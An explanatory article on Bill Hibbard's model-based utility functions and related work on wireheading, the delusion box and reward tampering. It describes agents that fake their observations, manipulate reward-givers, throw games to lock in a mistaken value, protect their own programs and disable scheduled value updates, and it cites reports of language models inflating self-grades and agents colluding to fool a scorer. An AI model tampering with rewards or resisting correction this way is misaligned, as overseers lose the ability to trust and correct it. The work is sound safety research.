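# Bill Hibbard's Model-Based Utility Functions

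## The problems known by 2011: rewards for smiles and the delusion box

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed model-based utility functions as a way to give goals to an AI system that has to learn about the world for itself. The system learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then computes how good things are from the state of that model instead of from its raw observations or a reward signal.

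Hibbard (2012) proposed model-based utility functions to fix faults that other researchers had found, mostly in 2011, in the usual ways of giving an agent a goal. Those faults are easiest to see in a simple mathematical description of an agent, which Hibbard adopted from the researchers he was answering.

### The agent and its utility function

In this framework, an agent is anything that acts on its environment and receives observations in return. At each time step, the agent takes one action a and receives one observation o, each from a finite set. The interaction history h is the record of all its actions and observations so far. The agent has no other information about the world, so its designers have to state any goal as a function of h. They use a utility function u, which gives each possible history a number from 0 to 1.

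In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) prefers numbers to rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because rules can conflict. A police robot that sees a gunman aiming at a victim cannot obey both a rule against harming people and a rule against letting them come to harm. Hibbard lists the nine possible outcomes (each of the two people may end up dead, wounded or unhurt), gives each a value between 0 and 1 that depends mostly on what happens to the victim, and multiplies each value by the outcome's probability. With his figures, the robot shoots because shooting at the gunman has an expected value of 0.764, compared with 0.36 for holding fire.

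Most actions also matter for what the agent can do later, and a full account has to look further ahead than one shot. Write ha for the history h followed by the action a, and hao for the same history followed by the observation o. Let ρ(o | ha) be the probability that the agent gives to observing o after taking action a. The value v of a history is then

v(h) = u(h) + γ maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

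The upper line defines the value of a history as its utility now plus γ times the value of the best next action, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The lower line defines the value of an action as the average value of the histories it might lead to, weighted by their probability. Each line uses the other, so the calculation branches out over possible futures, as a chess player considers a move, the replies to it, and the moves after those. The agent takes the action with the highest v(ha). The discount keeps the total finite. With γ = 0.9, utility ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of the same utility now, and no future can have a value above 10.

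These equations don't specify how the agent makes predictions or what its utility function rewards. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent he described in full in 2005, predicts using every computer program that would have produced its observations so far, giving more weight to shorter programs. Its utility is a reward, a number included in each observation. Hutter proved that no other agent can get more reward than AIXI in one environment without getting less in another, but no real computer could carry out AIXI's calculation.

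Researchers call any agent that maximizes such a reward a reinforcement-learning agent. A practical example is DeepMind's 2013 program, which learned to play seven Atari games using the game score as its reward.

### Rewards for human happiness

Hibbard's own first proposal was of this kind. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in a computer graphics journal, rejected laws for intelligent machines because laws are ambiguous, and worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer" hunting for loopholes. He wanted to give the machines emotions instead, above all love for every human being. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had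 been doing and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard did foresee one problem, that a machine maximizing average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, and he recommended a mother's love for each of her children as a better model than any single number.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used this passage as an example of technical failure in a 2006 draft of a book chapter on AI risk. He asked whether a network that had learned to recognize smiling people would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it would, a superintelligent machine that relied on the network for its values might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, which are far easier to make than happy people.

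In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this story contradictory because its AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face. He had already told Yudkowsky, in a mailing list message of June 5, 2006, that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognizes faces and voices more accurately than a person does.

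Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. He replied the next day that programmers tend to call an AI stupid to the extent that its behavior differs from what they wanted. He argued that the AI is its code, so it doesn't review the code and return it if the code does the wrong thing. While the AI is too weak to make molecular smiley faces, nobody has occasion to correct it for counting them as smiles. Once it can make them, the frowns of a few programmers count for very little compared with so many tiny faces.

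*Magical Categories* (2008) gives the longer version of the argument. Yudkowsky grants that a machine can trivially tell two images apart, but it must also learn which images count as smiles, and a set of labeled examples leaves that boundary very loosely fixed. There are 2^65536 possible black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side, and 2^(2^65536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Suppose the training pictures include smiles labeled as smiles, and frowns, cats, boats and cars labeled as non-smiles. A concept of "smile" that includes molecular smiley faces fits those pictures exactly as well as one that excludes them. The machine will learn one or the other depending on how it generalizes, because the pictures don't contain the information about what people care about that determines which concept is right.

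Yudkowsky seems to be right on this point. Hibbard's reply concerns what a superintelligence could perceive, but a machine can perceive a difference without its reward depending on it. Hibbard fairly complained, however, that Yudkowsky was attacking a design Hibbard had since changed. In a 2004 paper, Hibbard had proposed that the machine keep relearning how to recognize people and their happiness, using the agreement of the people it currently recognized as the test. In a further message on June 7, 2006, he rejected hard-wired recognition outright, partly because the machine would have to keep recognizing people even if they one day took other physical forms. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs. He wrote in 2008 that a machine that learns from human agreement might mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying yes.

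*Magical Categories* also objects that a powerful enough machine, even with a perfect concept of a smile, could take real human faces, wire them into permanent smiles and make copies. Hibbard later concedes nearly the same point in his book, where he writes that the 2001 proposal is open to corruption because it may lead AI systems to alter people so that they express more happiness. He classes the problem as a form of wireheading.

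### From rats to rewards

Wireheading means getting a high score by corrupting the source of the score instead of doing what the score is meant to measure. The word comes from experiments on rats. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner inserted wires into rats' brains and gave them a lever that sent a current through the wire. Depending on where the wire ended, the rats went to great lengths to press the lever or to avoid it. In later experiments, as Hibbard recounts in his book, rats that could choose between food and the current preferred the current to the point of starvation. A brain's reward signals normally accompany things that are good for the animal, such as eating, but the current produced them without any such benefit.

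An AI system that works for reward has the same weakness, and it may have far more ways to exploit it than a rat with one lever. Hutter himself had discussed the possibility that AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its rewards from people, would manipulate or threaten those people. According to the online reference entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to control the channel that delivers its reward.

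The general case followed in 2011. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. Human beings have other goals, so such agents will often work at cross-purposes to us. If an agent can rearrange its surroundings so that the reward arrives whether or not it has done the job, then rearranging them is the better plan by its own standard. Dewey's remedy was an agent that starts out not knowing its utility function and learns it, provided that its designers tell it what would count as evidence. (Peter de Blanc raised a different difficulty in the same year, about what becomes of a goal when the agent's basic concepts change.)

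### Ring and Orseau's delusion box

Dewey's argument concerns agents that seek reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a paper for the same 2011 conference, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked whether agents with other kinds of goal would do any better. They imagined a device called the delusion box, which sits between the agent and the rest of the world and can rewrite every observation before the agent receives it. Each action of the agent has two parts, an ordinary action on the world and a small program for the box to run. At the start the program changes nothing, but the agent may replace it with any other. Self-delusion means choosing to use the box, which stands for all the real shortcuts that an intelligent machine might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that gives it reward.

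For a reward-seeking agent the temptation is plain, since the reward is part of the observation and the box can set it to 1, the maximum, at every step. The agent may be unsure that the box exists, however, and Ring and Orseau worked out how sure it has to be. Let P be the probability that it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves an existing box alone. Using the box is worth at least P, even if the attempt earns nothing at all in a world without one. Leaving it alone is worth at most rP + 1 − P: the agent gets r if the box exists, and at the very best a perfect 1 if it does not. Using the box must therefore be the better choice once

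P > rP + 1 − P, which is the same as P > 1 / (2 − r).

If honest work brings an average reward of r = 0.6, the threshold for P is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. At P = 0.70, the bounds don't settle whether the agent will use the box, because using it is worth at least 0.70 and abstaining might be worth as much as 0.72. At P = 0.75, using the box is worth at least 0.75 and abstaining at most 0.70, so the agent uses it. It may well do so at a lower P, since the calculation assumes that honest work earns a perfect reward in every world without a box. Increasing r raises the threshold, to about 0.95 when r = 0.95, but the threshold stays below 1 for any r below 1. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as sure of the box as the argument requires.

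Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, describes this case as precisely analogous to the rat and its lever, because the agent's own action raises the reward it observes. Agents without a reward signal have no exact counterpart to the wire, but he considers the delusion box a natural extension of the idea to them.

Ring and Orseau define a goal-seeking agent as one that gets utility 1 when it reaches its goal and 0 at all other times, with each step of delay halving the value of success. Because the agent judges success only by its observations, it can program the delusion box to show it the shortest series of observations that would count as success. Suppose that series takes three steps, while really reaching the goal takes six. If P is the probability that the box works, using it is worth at least P/8, while really reaching the goal is worth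 at most 1/64. The agent therefore uses the box if P exceeds 1/8.

The prediction-seeking agent gets utility 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. At first it has to study the world closely, but it takes fewer mistakes to learn that the world contains a delusion box than to learn everything else about that world. Once the agent thinks a box more likely than not, it programs the box to replace real observations, which it might fail to predict, with an easily predictable sequence. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker both cut themselves off from real observations in this way. The reward-seeker need only overwrite its reward, and can still receive accurate information about everything else.

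The knowledge-seeking agent is the only one that does not consistently use the box. Its utility is −ρ(h), the negative of the probability it would have given beforehand to its whole history, so it does best by arriving at a history it had thought very improbable. (This utility runs from −1 to 0, outside the usual range, but that doesn't affect the argument.) Such a history rules out many of the worlds the agent had considered possible. The box's output doesn't help rule out worlds, because the agent wrote the program and the output looks the same in every world that has a box. To narrow down which of those worlds it is in, the agent has to observe the real world. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an ideal version of the agent that can already predict its environment correctly, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

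They present all of this as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and Hibbard agrees that the arguments fall short of complete proofs. But the arguments cover a wide class of agents. They don't depend on AIXI's particular way of making predictions, so a better method of learning about the world would not by itself stop an agent from using the delusion box.

A deluded agent would not necessarily be harmless. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's program inside the environment, where other things can alter it. They consider a special case in which the only possible alteration turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to show a reward of zero. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact, because with the box available it can lose reward only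 if its program is altered. A goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place before deluding itself, and Ring and Orseau mention hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats among the ways to make a place safe.

The knowledge-seeking agent resists the delusion box, but Hibbard was not satisfied with it as a solution. Its utility function allows only one aim, and he wanted a method that would work for the many tasks people might give an AI system. In his book, he adds that such an agent is still prone to the harmful side effects of single-minded goals, such as taking resources from people or deceiving them.

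## 2012: computing utility from a learned model

Hibbard's alternative began with an observation about his own mind. He writes in the 2012 paper that his dogs are out of sight, but he is confident they are in the kitchen and, because he cannot hear them, believes they are resting. He cares about their happiness and judges it from his mental model of the house rather than from what he can see at that moment. If he watches a film that evening, he won't mistake what he sees and hears for real events. He wanted an AI agent to judge its situation in the same way.

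### Two steps from history to utility

The agent first learns an environment model, the program that best explains its interaction history h. Hibbard uses programs that can make random choices, because a single program of this kind can describe an unpredictable world. Let P(h | q) be the probability that program q would produce the observations in h in response to the actions in h, and let |q| be the length of the program in bits. The model is then

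λ(h) = the q that maximizes P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|)

This is the most probable program given the history, by Bayes' theorem, if each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0 and 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 each time gives that history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin gives it 0.125, so the coin program is more probable if it is at least one bit shorter. If the agent goes on to see about four 1s for every 0, the first program will become more probable.

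The second step uses the model's internal states, the values of its own variables, which stand for things in the world whether or not the agent can observe them. Let z be one possible history of those states, and let P(z | h, q) be its probability given everything the agent has done and observed. The designers supply a function u_q(h, z), which gives the utility if z is what really happened. The agent averages over the possibilities:

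u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

If u_q is 1 when a certain person is healthy and 0 otherwise, this sum is the model's probability that the person is healthy. The agent then plans as before, using the model for its predictions and this u for its utility.

The resulting utility is still a function of the interaction history, as the framework requires. But it depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations, which Hibbard calls a critical difference from the agents that Ring and Orseau studied. If the agent has switched on a device that fakes its observations, its history includes that action, and the model can take the device into account.

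Nobody knows an algorithm that always finds the best program, so Hibbard accepts approximations, such as searching only programs below a certain length or using existing methods to learn simpler kinds of model. With these, a computer can calculate the utility in finite time.

Designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned anything, so the function cannot refer to the variables of a model that doesn't exist yet. This hardly matters in chess, because the designers know the whole environment and can program it in. If they know nothing about the environment, they cannot write a model-based utility function. The physical world is too complicated to program in advance, but designers know that it contains people, businesses and pollutants, and can describe them. This description is the specification. For a particular person, it might combine a name, an address, photographs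 and recordings. Hibbard assumes that the agent has an algorithm for matching the specification to a structure in its model, but he does not provide one. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning.

A training period gives the agent time to learn a model. Until time step M, the agent follows a training utility function that makes it explore, and then it switches to the mature, model-based one. In his book, Hibbard suggests that the utility function of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent could serve as the training function. The designers may choose M from experience with similar environments, or the agent may set it by checking how well its model predicts. An agent in the real world would need to keep learning after M, so Hibbard allows the two functions to alternate.

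### An agent that guesses a hidden variable

Hibbard defined a very small environment to show that such an agent would leave the delusion box alone. It has three variables, s, r and v, each true or false. At every step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true, except that there is a 1 percent chance the result is reversed.

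The agent normally sees s and v but never r. If it sets the action variable b to true, it instead sees two values it chooses, so b works as a simple delusion box. Another action variable, a, is the agent's guess. The specification sets utility to 1 when a equals the environment variable that the agent does not observe, and to 0 otherwise.

Hibbard argues, without a complete proof, that the agent will very probably learn the true rules during training. While b is false, the pairs of values the agent sees usually repeat in a cycle of seven. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they cannot account for the cycle alone. If the agent fakes its observations for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached without the interruption. The environment must therefore store the sequence somewhere the faking doesn't affect, which takes at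 least three variables. Hibbard also wrote a short program that tried 1,458 candidates of the simplest possible form, and only the correct rules reproduced the cycle. Once the agent has this model, the specification matches r.

To guess r, the agent needs to know what s was one step earlier. If it was looking at that step, it knows. Suppose instead that it looks for a while and then sets b to true for good. It can work out the first hidden value of s from values it has already seen, apart from the 1 percent noise, so the guess based on that value is right 99 percent of the time. The same is true of the second. The third hidden value depends on the first, so a reversal at either point can spoil the guess, which is right only if chance reversed neither value or both:

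0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802

The fourth guess is right about 97.1 percent of the time and the hundredth about 66 percent, as accuracy falls toward the 50 percent expected from chance. Faking observations for even a single step lowers the agent's expected utility by 0.01, at the guess for which it needed the missing value. Faking brings no offsetting gain, because utility depends on r in the model, and fake observations don't change r.

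In the book, Hibbard gives a score of 0.99 for an agent that keeps looking and 0.5 for one that never looks. The 0.99 seems slightly too low. In his framework, the agent acts at each step and then observes. When it guesses r, it has already seen the previous value of s, and r is an exact copy of that value. The noise affects only the new s, so an agent that keeps looking should score 1.

The order of moves also matters in Hibbard's second example, where the agent predicts a variable it can see. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random, and each guess is about its value at the next step. The agent has to guess before it sees the current value, so its latest observation is two steps older than the value it is predicting. It can therefore be sure only half the time, and its average should be 0.75. Hibbard reasons that the agent can be sure on three steps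 out of four, for an average of 0.875, compared with 0.5 if it fakes its observations all the time.

In both examples the agent still does better by looking than by not looking, so Hibbard's conclusion stands. In the second example, though, it only needs to look once every four steps, when the variable takes its new value. On the other three steps, faking its observations would neither help nor hurt the agent.

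### What looking is worth

Hibbard concludes from these examples that agents with model-based utility functions "need to sharpen the probabilities" in the formula for u(h) to get high utility, and that they have to keep observing the world to do so.

This argument fits a utility function that rewards correct guesses. An agent that thinks r equally likely to be true or false can expect only 0.5 from its guess, and any evidence that moves its estimate toward 0 or 1 raises that expectation. The argument doesn't work the same way for a more realistic goal that Hibbard also mentions, "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 that John Smith is healthy, so that u(h) = 0.7. If the agent checks, its estimate will rise to 1 with probability 0.7 and fall to 0 with probability 0.3, so the average is still 0.7. A more certain estimate has no value by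 itself, so the agent so far has no reason to check. It also has no reason to delude itself with faked reports of good health, because an accurate model accounts for the faking and leaves the estimate unchanged.

Looking helps if the agent can act on what it sees. Suppose a treatment cures half of sick people but makes 30 percent of healthy people sick. If the agent checks first and treats John Smith only if he is sick, the probability that he ends up healthy is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If it treats him without checking, the probability is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64. An agent that doesn't look should therefore leave him untreated, which gives a probability of 0.7. Looking raises the probability by 0.15, entirely because it lets the agent make a better choice of treatment.

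The stronger general argument is that faked observations don't change what the agent values and may hide something it could have used. Hibbard came close to this in his 2013 note on wireheading, with an explanation that doesn't rely on sharper estimates. He writes that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he predicts, from his model of the world, that he would stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife, and that this would be bad for things he cares about now.

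Hibbard acknowledges that the 2012 paper has two examples and no theorem covering a broad class of agents. He also concedes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything and no longer needs to observe. In the book, he answers that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent will ever predict it perfectly.

The approach also depends on the model being accurate. Hibbard writes that if he mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. He offers this as a much simpler failure than wireheading, but an inaccurate model could also reintroduce wireheading. If the agent's model treated faked health reports as genuine, faking them would raise its estimate from 0.7 toward 1, giving the agent an incentive to fake them.

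### Everitt and Hutter's condition

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, turn the argument into a short theorem. They divide the state of the world into the delusion, which is any distortion between the true signal and what the agent receives, and the inner state, which is everything else, such as the position on a chessboard. The theorem assumes that utility depends only on the inner state. When the agent averages utility over the states that an action might lead to, the delusion then drops out of the sum, so the agent has no incentive to create one.

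The argument depends almost entirely on this assumption. Everitt and Hutter give an example of an agent whose utility is a function of the state of the world, but the function values the reward as it appears after any distortion. This agent does best in a state where its sensor always shows 1, so it deludes itself. Computing utility from a model therefore does not prevent self-delusion if the function values the wrong thing in the model.

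Hibbard's second example shows how easily this could happen. Its specification refers to "the environment variable that is observed", which he intends to match the real variable s. If the matching algorithm picked the agent's own observation instead, the agent could fake an observation equal to its last guess at every step and score a perfect 1.

An agent that is still learning its utility function can also tamper with the evidence it learns from. Everitt and Hutter describe a chess-playing agent that learns its utility function from a reward signal. It gives a probability of 2/3 to the true function, which values losing at −1, and 1/3 to a mistaken one, which values losing at 1. On its current beliefs, losing has an expected utility of −1/3, which is worse than a neutral position, valued at 0 by both functions. But if the agent loses and also fixes the reward signal at 1, it will become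 certain that the mistaken function is correct, and that function values the loss at 1. So it loses on purpose, even though neither function values delusion and the theorem's assumption holds for both.

To fix this, they let the agent take an action only if the rewards it expects afterward match those implied by its current beliefs about value. Under this rule, losing is worth −1/3 again, and the agent tries to win. Their proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and they left longer sequences for future work.

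Hibbard did not fully accept Everitt and Hutter's account of his idea. He told them privately that his model-based utility functions were different in spirit from functions of the inner state. One obvious difference is that their functions ignore the delusion by assumption, while Hibbard's example agents avoid it because they would lose information. Everitt and Hutter replied in a footnote that a similar argument seems to apply to both.

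### Later work on reward tampering

Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, credit Hibbard with what they call belief-based rewards. The reward function receives the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. The observations serve only to keep the beliefs tied to reality. In their example, an agent earns reward for diamonds in a goal area and can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by taping up pictures if the reward depends on what the camera shows, but there is a reward function based on where the agent believes the diamonds are that makes it collect real ones.

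This works only if the reward function evaluates the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent may gain reward by getting into belief states that the function evaluates incorrectly. The observations must also sometimes show how the task is going, or the agent's beliefs can't track it. In this analysis, the agent has an incentive to keep its observations informative because they affect its next action, as in the John Smith example.

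Further learning can change how a model stores its beliefs, so that the reward function misinterprets them. One model might store 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the old order would then encourage the opposite behavior. An agent that foresees this may try to stop its model from changing. Everitt and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the agent plans as though its current model will stay in use, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

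In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to goals other than reward by replacing its total reward with any continuous utility function of the history. Continuity roughly means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the utility. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for any such function. Without continuity there may be none. For example, if the utility is 1 − 1/t when a button is first pressed at step t, waiting one more step is always better. A discounted sum of Hibbard's utilities is continuous, and they cite him among those who had suggested other utility functions for agents like AIXI. They think that a utility function people can specify for themselves may be important for AI alignment. Their theorem doesn't determine which function to specify, so it doesn't remove the need for Everitt and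 Hutter's assumption.

Later experiments support the original complaint about rewards. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models, in some runs using each model's grade for its own answer as the reward. On a task of writing one-sentence summaries, Llama-3.1-8B's grades for its own answers rose to about 0.95 in those runs, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside grade as the reward, its accuracy was about 0.20. Separating the grade from the reward reduced grade inflation on this task from about 0.92 to 0.55.

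*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports much the same behavior in a simulated puzzle. The agents were rewarded for keeping an internal need satisfied. They solved the puzzle in 71 of 80 runs, but in only 2 of 80 when they could also tamper. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents worked together in July 2026 to find ways to fool or tamper with the automated scorer of a test they were taking.

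Hibbard's result does not transfer directly to language models like these. His agent chooses its actions by calculating u(h), so designers can change what it pursues by changing u. A language model has no such explicit function. Training with rewards adjusts the network, and any goals it then has result from that training. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cautions against assuming that an agent adopts its training reward as its effective utility function, and lists a theory that could predict the effective function from the training as an advance still to be made. In the spirit of Hibbard's proposal, developers could try to compute the training reward from a network's internal states. They would first have to find something like John Smith's health among those states, and even then they could not be sure that the trained system would value his health.

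## 2012 to 2015: learning human values and keeping them current

A powerful AI system with a goal as narrow as John Smith's health might harm everyone else in pursuing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example of an AI whose only goal is to compute pi, and which may destroy the human species to remove threats and gain computing resources. In a second 2012 paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard replies that an agent takes such steps only if they increase its utility. If its utility depends on what people value, harming them won't increase it.

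Designers can't just write down such a utility function, because people are bad at stating their own values. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm had recently surveyed the psychological evidence. In one experiment, men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and the researchers sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many of the men readily explained why they had preferred that photograph.

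Hibbard based his alternative on machine translation. Programs that learned from large samples of real language use had overtaken programs built on linguists' rules, so an AI system might learn human values from people in a similar way. But only a powerful AI system could do this, and such a system is not safe until it has learned human values. Hibbard calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

### An agent that learns but does not act

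His solution divides the work between two agents. The learning agent only finds the program that best explains its interaction history. The history has to include actions, or the resulting model would not cover how people respond to an AI system. Since it would be unsafe to let the learning agent act, many surrogate agents act in its place. Each surrogate talks with one person and has no contact with the other surrogates, so none of them can learn how society as a whole works. For a period set by the designers, the learning agent watches these conversations and how people interact with each other and with physical objects. An acting agent then uses the learned model to choose actions in the real world.

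Hibbard gives a short proof that the learning agent will report accurately and do nothing harmful in the process. The agent maximizes only the probability of a program given the history. That history is complete when the calculation starts, so no report can change it, and the agent can do no better than to report the most probable program. Although the history may contain clues about what people plan to do with the model, the agent has no formula for predicting the effects of its report, so it cannot choose a report for its effects.

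The proof assumes that the system computes this formula exactly, but any real system would have to approximate it. The proof also does not cover the surrogates, which Hibbard assumes are safe and about as capable as people. Isolation may keep a surrogate from manipulating society, but the surrogate could still mislead the one person it talks to. Part of the original problem therefore remains, because someone has to build many safe, human-level AI systems before the learning can begin.

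### Ratings from model humans

The finished model includes a model human for each person on a list that the designers compile. Nobody knows how to work out a person's values from the variables of such a model, so Hibbard has the acting agent talk to the model humans, much as the surrogates talked to the real people. The agent lets a model human explore a possible future through simulated sights and sounds, and asks for a rating from 0 to 1. Model humans can rate far more futures than any real person would have time to consider. Parents or guardians give the ratings for young children.

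The utility of a future is the average of these ratings after an adjustment:

u = (1/N) Σ f(r)

Here N is the number of people, r is one person's rating, and f is a function that rises more steeply at low ratings than at high ones. Hibbard does not specify its exact shape. With f(r) = r(3 − r)/2, for example, raising one person's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.135 to the sum, while raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.065. The agent therefore gains more by helping people who are badly off.

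In the book, Hibbard considers going further and counting only the lowest rating, in the spirit of John Rawls's theory of justice. He decides against it, partly because one inconsolable person could then make it almost impossible to increase utility. He counts people who have died as a rating of 0, because if they dropped out of the average, the agent could raise it by causing the deaths of people who give low ratings. Hibbard had seen a similar danger in 2001.

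In the 2012 paper, Hibbard argues that such an agent would not cause human extinction. Every sane person would rate extinction close to 0, so its utility is close to 0, and an agent that tries to increase utility will not choose it. He says the same of anything a large majority of people abhor. The argument depends on a model that accurately predicts both that an action would lead to extinction and how people would rate the result.

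Even with a perfect model, the argument doesn't rule out the agent taking risks. Suppose utility is 0.6 on the present course, and a new technology has a 95 percent chance of raising it permanently to 0.7 and a 5 percent chance of causing immediate extinction, which has a utility of 0. The expected utility is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, so the agent adopts the technology. Many people would refuse that gamble, but the agent only asks them to rate futures one at a time.

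### Which people do the rating

In the simplest version of the design, the modeled humans judge the future they live in. The agent can then increase its utility by altering people to make them easier to please. Hibbard illustrates this with a drawing of an AI system performing brain surgery on a man so that he will reward it whether or not it helps him. His 2001 proposal had the same weakness.

Hibbard's fix is to have people as they are now rate the future. The agent runs two copies of its model, one set in the future being rated and one set in the present. It sends sights and sounds from the future copy to a model human in the present copy, who decides where to look next and then rates that future. Suppose a drug would make everyone content with whatever happened to them. People who had taken it might rate their lives 1, but if people today would rate that future 0.1, the agent uses 0.1.

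The book expresses the fix by giving the utility function more than one history. A two-argument function u(h_m, h') evaluates a possible future history h' using a model learned from the history h_m. It can be corrupted if the people who give the ratings also come from h'. The three-argument function u(h_m, h_x, h') evaluates h' using a model learned from h_m and raters taken from h_x. The acting agent sets h_x to its history so far, so its later actions cannot change the raters. The list of people also comes from the present, so the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

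### Why the values need updating

Hibbard wants the judges to change over time. He asks whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and says future people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems kept serving our values. The agent's model of people should also become more accurate with time. In the second 2012 paper he had mentioned risks in letting the utility function change, but in the book he considers outdated values the bigger risk. The agent therefore periodically relearns its model and people's values. To update the list of people, he suggests that those already on it could decide by consensus who else counts as human.

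These updates conflict with a result from Hibbard's first 2012 paper, where he asked whether an agent might rewrite its own utility function and then delude itself. At each step, his agent chooses both an action and the program it will follow from then on, and it judges every choice by its current utility function. Suppose the best program, π*, at some point switches to a different program because the switch has a strictly higher value. After at least one possible observation, the new program must then do better than π* would have done. But π* by definition picks the best combination of action and program at every point, so no program can do better and π* never makes the switch.

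The proof assumes that the discount is constant, that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, that the agent has enough computing power for the calculation, and that the agent changes its program only for a strict gain. The proof applies to any utility function, model-based or not.

The agent doesn't choose a scheduled update, so the proof doesn't rule it out. But the same reasoning gives the agent a motive to remove the schedule. Suppose people today rate a city with private cars 0.8 and a city without them 0.5, and the agent predicts that in ten years these ratings will be reversed. After the update, it will get rid of the cars. By today's ratings, this loses 0.3 at every later step, so the agent does better by disabling the update first, unless doing so loses even more. More generally, Hibbard told Muehlhauser (2015), in *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*,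 that if designers add any "special" action that does not serve the agent's utility function, the agent may remove it.

### Cake or death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses the term motivated value selection for an agent's attempts to manipulate how it acquires its values. In his example, an agent thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the right thing to value. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right.

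If the agent judges its future actions by its present values, asking is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1. Not asking leads it to cause three deaths, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Judging each outcome by the values it would have at the time corrects this mistake, because asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. But if the agent already expects the answer to be "cake", asking would lead to one cake, worth 1, so it again prefers not to ask and to get 1.5.

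Armstrong proposes a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. An agent that can foresee what it will be told about values should already have changed its values to match. No action should then change, on average, the probability the agent gives to any set of values, even when it accounts for other facts.

He did not know how to build an agent that obeys this rule, so he also designed one that is indifferent to updates. Whenever its utility function changes, it receives compensation that cancels any expected gain or loss. The agent pursues its old goal until the change and its new goal afterward. However, it would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. It may also have no motive to keep its updating mechanism working.

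### Learning from past updates

Hibbard's own answer came from a different problem. In a short 2014 paper, *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, he considers how an agent could tell whether a bigger computer would be worth having. The agent can't work this out by planning ahead, because it would need the bigger computer to calculate what it would do with one. But if its results improved after earlier upgrades, it can predict that another will help.

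To evaluate its actions, the self-modeling agent first adds up the discounted utility that followed each past action, up to the present. It then learns a model that predicts these totals, and takes the action with the highest predicted total. Hibbard compares the agent to DeepMind's Atari program, which learned to predict the score it could expect after each move. Since the agent has little evidence about actions it has never tried, he adds a training stage in which the designers force it to upgrade itself and expose it to damage.

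In the book's version, the value at time t of an action taken at step i is

Vᵢ = [Σ γ^(j−i) u(hᵢ₋₁, hᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1)), summed from j = i to t

The model and the judges come from the history hᵢ₋₁, which ends just before the action. The events the judges judge are in hⱼ. The division compensates for the shorter record of recent actions. With γ = 0.9, an action followed so far by one step with a utility of 0.6 has a value of 0.6/0.1 = 6, the same value it would have if the utility were 0.6 at every step forever.

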